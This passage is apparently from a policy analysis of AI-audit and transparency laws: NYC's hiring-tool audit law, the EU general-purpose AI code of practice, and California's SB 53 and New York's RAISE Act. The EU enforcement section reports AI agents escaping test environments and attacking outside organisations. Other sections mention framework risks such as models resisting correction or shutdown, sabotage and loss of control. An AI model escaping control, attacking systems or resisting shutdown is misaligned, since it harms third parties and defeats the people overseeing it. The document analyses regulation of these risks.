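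Employers can also share an audit that combines their data, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at a small employer, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. At a larger employer, it advances 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women, a ratio of 1. Across both employers, it advances 410 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.95. The small employer can publish the combined figure as long as it gave its own data to the auditor.

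### Few published audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

Other counts from the law's first year or so are similarly low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen published audits in the first six months. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies by September 2024, and that two of them had since removed their audits. The removals may have been lawful, because employers can take down a summary six months after they last use the tool.

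We can't tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list several innocent reasons why an employer might have no visible audit. It may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It may also never have heard of the law, or may have decided not to publish its audit. Because an outsider can't tell these cases apart, researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

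The share of covered employers that had published an audit was 100% if the law covered only the 18 whose audits the students found, but 9% if it covered 200 of the 391. Whether the law covers an employer depends on how much weight the employer gives to its software, so two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties. Usually only the employer knows that weight, so a researcher usually can't work out the true share.

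Letting employers decide also makes the published results hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, or to keep the audit private. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) set out to analyse all the audits published under the law, but even a complete collection leaves out the employers that published nothing.

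As in Dye's model of disclosure, employers can stay silent because outsiders can't tell whether they have anything to report. New York could make this harder by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it considers the software exempt, to explain why. Applicants could then ask about a missing audit, and the city could check the explanation. The state laws on frontier AI leave developers less room to exempt themselves because the laws use thresholds for computing power and revenue. Outsiders may still not know exactly how much computing power a developer used.

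### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they looked at the same companies.

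The department mostly waited for complaints, but few reached it. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, it misdirected 75% of their calls. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants also have trouble knowing when to complain, because employers that consider their software exempt don't have to tell applicants they use it.

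The comptroller's comparison is good evidence that the department missed problems, but all 32 companies in it had published an audit, so it doesn't show how many others should have. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells these audits, it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Those two steps would have revealed the most about whether employers that hadn't published an audit were breaking the law.

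The legal requirements appear not to have changed in 2026. In August the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still described the original law and rule. In a legal review that month, Cunningham and Witt (2026) also treated the comptroller's audit as the main news about the law.

Enforcement could become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, built a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. But many of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, and there seems to be no new count of published audits to show whether more employers now comply.

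### What happened to voluntary audits

At least one vendor had let outsiders audit its software before the law. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), cited in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), is a case study of candidate-screening software from pymetrics. Company employees and academic researchers wrote the study together. Nobody appears to have counted how many other vendors or employers commissioned audits before the law, or recorded what those audits covered, so there is no baseline for measuring whether the law crowded out voluntary audits. Even a count from 2021 might have included audits done in preparation for the law, because a council member had sponsored the bill in early 2020.

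There is some evidence that audits have narrowed to what the law requires. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain that their audit firm, Eticas, adapted its broader method for finding bias to the law's requirements and built software to automate the adapted method. The law allows auditors to examine more than the required ratios, but an employer gains no legal credit for paying them to do so.

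The availability of narrower audits doesn't show that they replaced broader ones. Without the law, an employer that bought a narrow audit might have bought a full one or none at all. The law crowded out part of an audit in the first case and added a limited audit in the second. Sales records from before and after the law could help separate these cases, especially records from vendors, since one audit of a vendor's tool can serve many employers.

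For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached the same conclusion from 15 interviews with 17 people, and could find only about 20 employers that had published an audit. The two accounts probably describe the same project, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. They are good evidence that the law didn't create the strong audit market that supporters of compulsory audits hope for, but they don't show how much voluntary auditing would have happened without it.

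Employers had legal reasons to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines for a single continuing violation could in theory reach $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help the people suing. They also note that no federal body had offered a safe harbour to employers that published audits under a local law. This gave lawyers a plausible reason to advise against publication, but it isn't evidence of how often they did.

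Law firms' published advice is more cautious. DLA Piper tells employers to obtain a compliant audit and post the summary, and suggests that outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which generally protects such advice from disclosure to an opponent in court. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that using AI in hiring without an audit can be risky even when no law requires one. The article responds to a December 2025 state law that expressly allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent. Liability may therefore encourage employers to test their tools voluntarily but discourage them from publishing the results, so researchers who count published audits would miss this testing.

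Some employers may have avoided the audit by giving up the software. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that people had described this to him as one result of the law. Some of his clients worried that without AI they would reach fewer applicants from diverse backgrounds. This is a second-hand account from one lawyer, but it shows another way a law could reduce voluntary audits, since employers that stop using the software have nothing to audit.

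### Displaced audits and ignored duties

Researchers need to count compulsory and voluntary audits separately. For example, suppose 100 employers use covered tools, and before any law, 10 of them buy a broad audit that also checks for age discrimination and tests whether the tool predicts job performance.

| | Employers with the narrow compulsory audit | Employers with a broad voluntary audit |
|---|---|---|
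| Before the law | 0 | 10 |
| Most employers comply, and the law displaces broad audits | 95 | 2 |
| Most employers ignore the law | 5 | 10 |

For New York, there are rough figures for the first column and almost none for the second. Generous giving may have lost its value as a signal in India, but voluntary bias audits in New York are unlikely to have lost theirs, because there were too few compulsory audits to make auditing common. Compulsory audits could still have displaced voluntary ones among the few employers and vendors that complied.

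The law is so weakly enforced that an employer could probably call its software exempt without much risk, so publishing an audit is in some ways voluntary. Applicants could in principle take that choice as a good sign about the employer, much as lenders in the UK were reassured when companies kept an optional audit. But Wright and colleagues found that the published material was of limited use to ordinary job seekers, who often struggled to find or understand it. Applicants who need a job are also less able than a bank to reward a careful company.

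If the law had displaced broader audits, the city could respond by requiring auditors to check more, or by making extra checks easier for outsiders to recognise. When most employers don't follow the existing duty, a more demanding audit could reduce compliance further by giving them another reason to decide that their software is exempt. The city would do better to clarify which tools the law covers and check employers' claims of exemption before expanding what auditors must test.

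## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act presumes that its strictest rules apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, so developers of the most capable models have less room than New York's employers to decide that a law doesn't cover them. The rules are binding, but developers can choose whether to sign a code of practice that sets out one way to follow them. The code calls for outside evaluation and detailed reports to the regulator. It could make developers check their models more thoroughly, or lead them to tell the regulator privately what they would otherwise have told the public.

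### Binding duties and an optional code

The AI Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to European Commission guidance, every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk", mainly the most capable ones, must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later.

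The 10²⁵ threshold is a tenth of the one in the California and Illinois laws. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group.

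The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow it will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

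A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, and must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For example, if it uses its own method to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, it has to persuade the Commission that the method is good enough.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed, and a 21-company version of the European Commission's list still includes all six.

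Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said it supported AI safety but, according to Outlook Business, considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai don't appear on the Commission's list of signatories either.

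Most leading Western developers signed the code, but this isn't good evidence that the law increased voluntary effort. The law's duties applied to them whether or not they signed, and signing was probably easier than designing and defending another way to comply. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies also had less freedom to choose among commitments than platforms had under the disinformation code, since platforms dropped individual measures, while xAI's partial signature left out whole chapters.

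### The safety framework and the model report

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. The framework normally has to define risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards for each. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

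At least once a year after releasing a model, the company must assess whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. Judging adequacy goes further than a compliance audit, but under the code the company does this assessment itself. The safety chapter calls for outside assurance about how the company manages risk only "as appropriate".

The company must also prepare a model report for the AI Office before it releases a model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. It must also contain all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples make it harder to report only the most favourable items, as the salesman does in Milgrom's model. The company draws the samples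 itself, though the AI Office can ask for more.

The company normally sends the report to the AI Office by the release date. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and provide the rest up to 15 business days later. The company must then update the report for its most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed.

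### When outside evaluation is required

The code requires qualified independent evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk. A company is exempt if it has shown that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Evaluators should get much deeper access than an ordinary customer, including to the model's internal calculations and to versions with the fewest safeguards.

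A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its model report. This is a "comply or explain" rule, like India's original rule on corporate giving, except that the company explains its choice to a regulator instead of the public. How much outside evaluation the rule produces will depend on which explanations the AI Office accepts.

The exception for similarly safe models could substantially reduce outside testing. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the clause as "pretty broad ranging". Suppose a developer releases four models in a year and has always paid outsiders to test each one. If the last three qualify as similarly safe to the first, the developer could cut its outside tests from four to one and still follow the code.

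The code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, with the same exception for similarly safe models. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

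### How the code compares with earlier practice

The code's commitments go beyond what many developers did voluntarily, but in some respects fall short of what the most active ones did. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in November 2025, it found that three had no public safety framework and that the frameworks of two others didn't mention internal or external audits. This is an imperfect baseline for voluntary practice because the code had already existed for four months.

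| Practice | What developers did voluntarily | What the code asks for | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Leading developers published one, in varying detail | A framework with specified contents, which the AI Office receives in full | Higher for most developers |
| Outside testing | Some developers arranged tests and influenced what evaluators could publish | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | Higher for developers that did little, possibly lower for those that had every model tested |
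| Access for evaluators after release | Mostly at the developer's discretion | Free access and protection from retaliation | Higher |
| Public report on a model | Long reports from some developers, little or nothing from others | A summary, where necessary | Higher for developers that published little, lower than the most detailed reports |
| Outside audit of risk management | Rare | Only "as appropriate" | About the same |

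The comparison shows what the code calls for, and companies may have done more or less. The FAR.AI talk predicted that the code would significantly affect companies' practices by mid-2026, but nobody appears to have tested this by comparing the same developers before and after the code.

Some of the companies that did more than the code requires may now do less. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework based mainly on the code. METR says it doesn't believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to an acceptable level, and warns that it may not fully comply, so the AI Office might not accept such a framework. But companies that want only to satisfy the regulator now have a convenient template, and could converge on it much as Indian companies converged on 2%.

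To prevent this, the code requires frameworks and evaluations to be at least "state of the art". If one developer finds a better way to test for dangerous capabilities, the others may have to adopt it, so the minimum should rise over time. This gives a leading developer a reason to innovate if the new method will be more expensive for its competitors than for itself. It could also make the developer hesitant to try new methods, because a one-time experiment might become a permanent duty.

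### Confidential reports and public summaries

The regulator gets far more information than the public. Companies send their frameworks, model reports and incident reports through a platform that, according to European Commission guidance, keeps them confidential. Under the code, they publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary". The model summaries must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards, according to the text quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A company could meet this requirement in a few pages.

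Confidential reports could encourage or discourage public ones. Suppose running and writing up a test costs a developer 10. Publishing the result would gain it 12 in goodwill but lose it 4 through criticism and the risk of lawsuits, so without the code the developer would lose 2 overall and wouldn't run the test. Under the code, it has to run and write up the test for the AI Office anyway. Publishing the result then brings a net gain of 8, so the developer publishes it.

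But customers may care less about a public report once they know that a regulator has read the full version. If publishing the result then earns only 3 in goodwill, less than the cost of 4, the developer will keep it confidential. A developer that would have earned 15 in goodwill before the code would have run the test and published the result voluntarily. Under the code, it would share the result only with the regulator, so the public would know less than before even though the regulator would know just as much.

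No published evidence from 2026 seems to show whether public reports have shrunk. A researcher could count the evaluations and sample outputs in each developer's public reports before and after August 2025. But newer models have more dangerous capabilities and need more tests, so a longer report might still leave out more. Meta would be a poor control group because the Act covers it too. US state laws that require public reports could also hide any effect of the code by stopping developers from cutting what they publish.

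AI Frontiers describes the summaries as a significant improvement because some companies had published no framework and many had left safety evaluations out of their public reports. This is a good argument about companies that had disclosed little, but it doesn't show whether companies that had disclosed a lot will continue to do so.

Public information remains useful to the regulator. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that companies had reported incidents involving their models but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She suggested that companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing, so they may not have deliberately withheld the incidents they didn't report. Even so, a regulator that relies only on confidential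 reports could miss what journalists and outside researchers find. It also needs enough experts to read the reports. When the code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from providers of these models, evaluate the models, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises further rules, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission gets access to a model and appoints independent experts to evaluate it. These evaluations could work like the back-checks in Gujarat, because the developer wouldn't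 choose who repeats its tests.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In another, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. According to the consultancy Nemko Digital, the Commission also asked what access outside evaluators had received and what developers had done about the evaluators' safety recommendations. The answers should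 help the AI Office judge whether developers use the code's exceptions reasonably.

The Commission then turned to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

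The code's signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If the lawyers are right, some of this goes beyond the Act and would be voluntary. But the code exists to help companies comply with the Act, so it's unclear whether the Commission could punish a signatory for breaking a commitment that the Act doesn't require.

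On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. All the companies had answered the August safety questions by then, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. Virkkunen spoke in November of investigations as a possible next step, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as "investigating" the two developers in October. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a formal proceeding, a model evaluation or a fine by early December.

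In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' declarations, including what companies report about their computing power and evaluation results. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

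## State transparency laws and AI developers' own safety frameworks

Under the EU code, the public may see only a summary of a developer's safety framework. California requires the largest developers to publish the framework itself and can fine them for not following it. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Most of the leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so the main question is whether they changed their promises once these became binding.

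### Voluntary commitments before the laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. They promised to have outsiders test their models, to publish reports on significant new models, and to protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

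At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic had introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in the same month as the summit.

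Companies kept these promises unevenly. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored the 16 signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study credited only public information, so some of those 11 may have had good security that they didn't describe.

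Reports on new models often came late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a report on it about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, reports that it fell to 40.

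The three scores aren't fully comparable. In 2023 the researchers collected public information, while in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports. Some developers disclosed new information in response, which accounts for part of the rise. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. Still, disclosure was probably getting worse in the year before SB 53 took effect. If developers published less in 2026 than in 2024, that alone would be poor evidence that the law had crowded out voluntary disclosure.

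### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach named in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts advising the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

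SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer manages risks from using its models internally and how it secures the weights of unreleased models, a subject on which most companies had disclosed almost nothing. The law doesn't specify how strict any of these measures must be. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

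Large developers have several continuing duties:

- They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- When they release a new model, or before, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
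- They must send that office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

SB 53 lets a developer include its report on a new model in a longer document that it publishes anyway. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Claude 4 models ran to about 120 pages, and a small fraction of that would probably satisfy the law. The requirement will therefore probably do more to prevent late or missing reports than to encourage long ones.

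The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law also prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable in the circumstances. This resembles the rule discussed earlier, which punishes deception but not honest mistakes.

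Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, moved assessments of internal use from public to confidential reports, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a list of amendments from the California State Assembly. The version described in an earlier Assembly analysis would also have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits, so much of the checking depends on the Attorney General, employees who report problems, and outsiders who read the documents.

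### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that passed a threshold for the number of operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

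The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with language from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the heavier duties now start at $500 million in revenue, as in California, and that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

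New York also sets up an office within its Department of Financial Services to receive incident reports. The office can write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could eventually decide how specific a framework must be. That could matter more than the penalties, because the effect of a binding promise depends heavily on its wording.

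### When a promise becomes binding

Suppose a careful AI developer and a careless one can each promise not to release a model with a certain dangerous capability until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work. The promise would bring either developer $6 million in extra business if customers believed it. The careful developer has a 5% chance of breaking the promise, and the careless one has a 50% chance. If there is no penalty for breaking it, both developers make the promise. Customers can't tell them apart, so the promise earns each perhaps $3 million.

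Suppose the state has a 50% chance of winning a case over any breach. Losing would cost the developer a $1 million fine and another $29 million in legal fees, managers' time and lost business. The expected legal cost of a breach is 0.5 × $30 million, or $15 million.

| Developer and promise | Chance of a breach | Expected legal cost of promising | Net gain if customers believe the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
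| Careful developer | 5% | $0.75 million | $5.25 million |
| Careless developer | 50% | $7.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| Careful developer, promise about an uncertain future | 30% | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |

The careless developer no longer makes the promise, so customers can believe the developer that does. In this case the law complements voluntary effort. The fine itself contributes very little to this effect. If the $1 million fine were the only cost of losing, a breach would cost $0.5 million on average, and the careless developer would still make the promise. California's actual maximum fine is also small relative to revenue, at 0.2% for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion.

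A developer can also avoid legal risk by making a promise too vague for anyone to prove broken, such as a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. The careful developer in the first row would prefer this only if the vague promise earned more than $5.25 million, meaning customers barely noticed the difference. In the last row, a vague promise is better if it earns just $2 million. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on promises about situations the developer can't predict, such as what it will do if its tests stop working or a competitor releases a dangerous model first. Outsiders probably care more about these promises than about most others.

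Under SB 53, a developer can also escape a promise by amending its framework. If the careless developer can always do this before breaking the promise, at a cost of $2 million in bad publicity, its expected cost falls from $7.5 million to $1 million. It will then make the promise again, and customers will have little reason to believe it. Making a framework binding is a good way to catch a developer that quietly ignores its policy, but does little to stop one that openly changes it.

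### How the frameworks changed

Developers were already revising their frameworks before SB 53 applied, and not all in the same direction. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind instead expanded its framework in September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. It added harmful manipulation as a risk and wrote more about models that might resist being corrected or shut down.

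xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final framework and published one in August. It contained an unusually precise condition for release, which was that the model must lie less than half the time on a particular test of honesty. An outsider could check this promise fairly easily, but it isn't very demanding. Meta's framework of February 2025 contained a much stronger promise, to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta couldn't reduce. But a risk counted as critical only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which left Meta a great deal of judgement. Measuring how specific a framework is and measuring how demanding it is can therefore give opposite answers.

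Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote a separate framework for complying with SB 53. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish its compliance plan for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic described much of it as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

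Two months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic said that earlier versions had tried to do both, and that the capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Anthropic also added a public roadmap of safety goals and promised to grade its progress.

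Competition explains Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause at least as well as SB 53 does, since the new condition is about competitors. The timing might suggest that Anthropic dropped the original pledge because it could now be fined for breaking it, and the numerical example predicts that a developer will drop this kind of promise. But Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in another document, which should have reduced the legal risk of keeping the pledge. The change is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul commitments, which had no condition about competitors, although companies set their own thresholds under them.

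OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, with the stated purpose of explaining how its practices align with new legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework includes risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU code names. Manipulation thus returned in a legal document a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary one. The EU code is a more likely cause of its return than SB 53, because California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation.

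### Separate documents for legal and voluntary promises

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a document written for the law as well as an older voluntary one. In the February 2026 copy of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk, and will use "separate documents" where legal requirements go further or differ. A copy from August contains the same passage. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says the framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

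These reasons are plausible, since covering the ten topics a statute lists, or the contents a code requires, would make any policy longer and harder for staff to use. But keeping the documents separate also has a legal advantage that neither company cites. If SB 53 binds a developer only to the document it labels as its compliance framework, the developer can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document and break them without being fined.

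Keeping a compliance document separate from a voluntary policy could help or hurt voluntary effort. The platforms that signed the EU's disinformation code had a single list of commitments, and they shortened it as audits approached. A developer with two documents doesn't have to choose between dropping a promise and risking a penalty for breaking it. However, the law adds no credibility to the developer's strongest promises, and the developer can weaken them later with little legal risk. Over several years, compliance documents might stay stable while voluntary policies gradually weaken. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy fits that pattern, but so far it is one change at one company.

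Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework may not fully protect a developer in court. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and a voluntary policy could meet that definition whatever the developer calls it. The law also bans any misleading statement by a developer about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claims to follow its voluntary policy could break the law without breaching its compliance framework. No court appears to have ruled on either point.

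### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

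OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and used substitute measures. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of independent work.

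Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, so it had an interest in a strict reading. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute shows how the law can make a framework more credible. Before 2026, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. Now it could point to a possible penalty, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of a sentence in the framework. But the defence depended on that sentence being unclear, and the law's protection for good-faith statements doesn't seem to cover a failure to follow the framework, so other developers may conclude that ambiguity is useful. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the law's minimum requirements very low, because a developer can choose its own plan and change it as needed, provided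 it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

### Incidents outside the reporting duty

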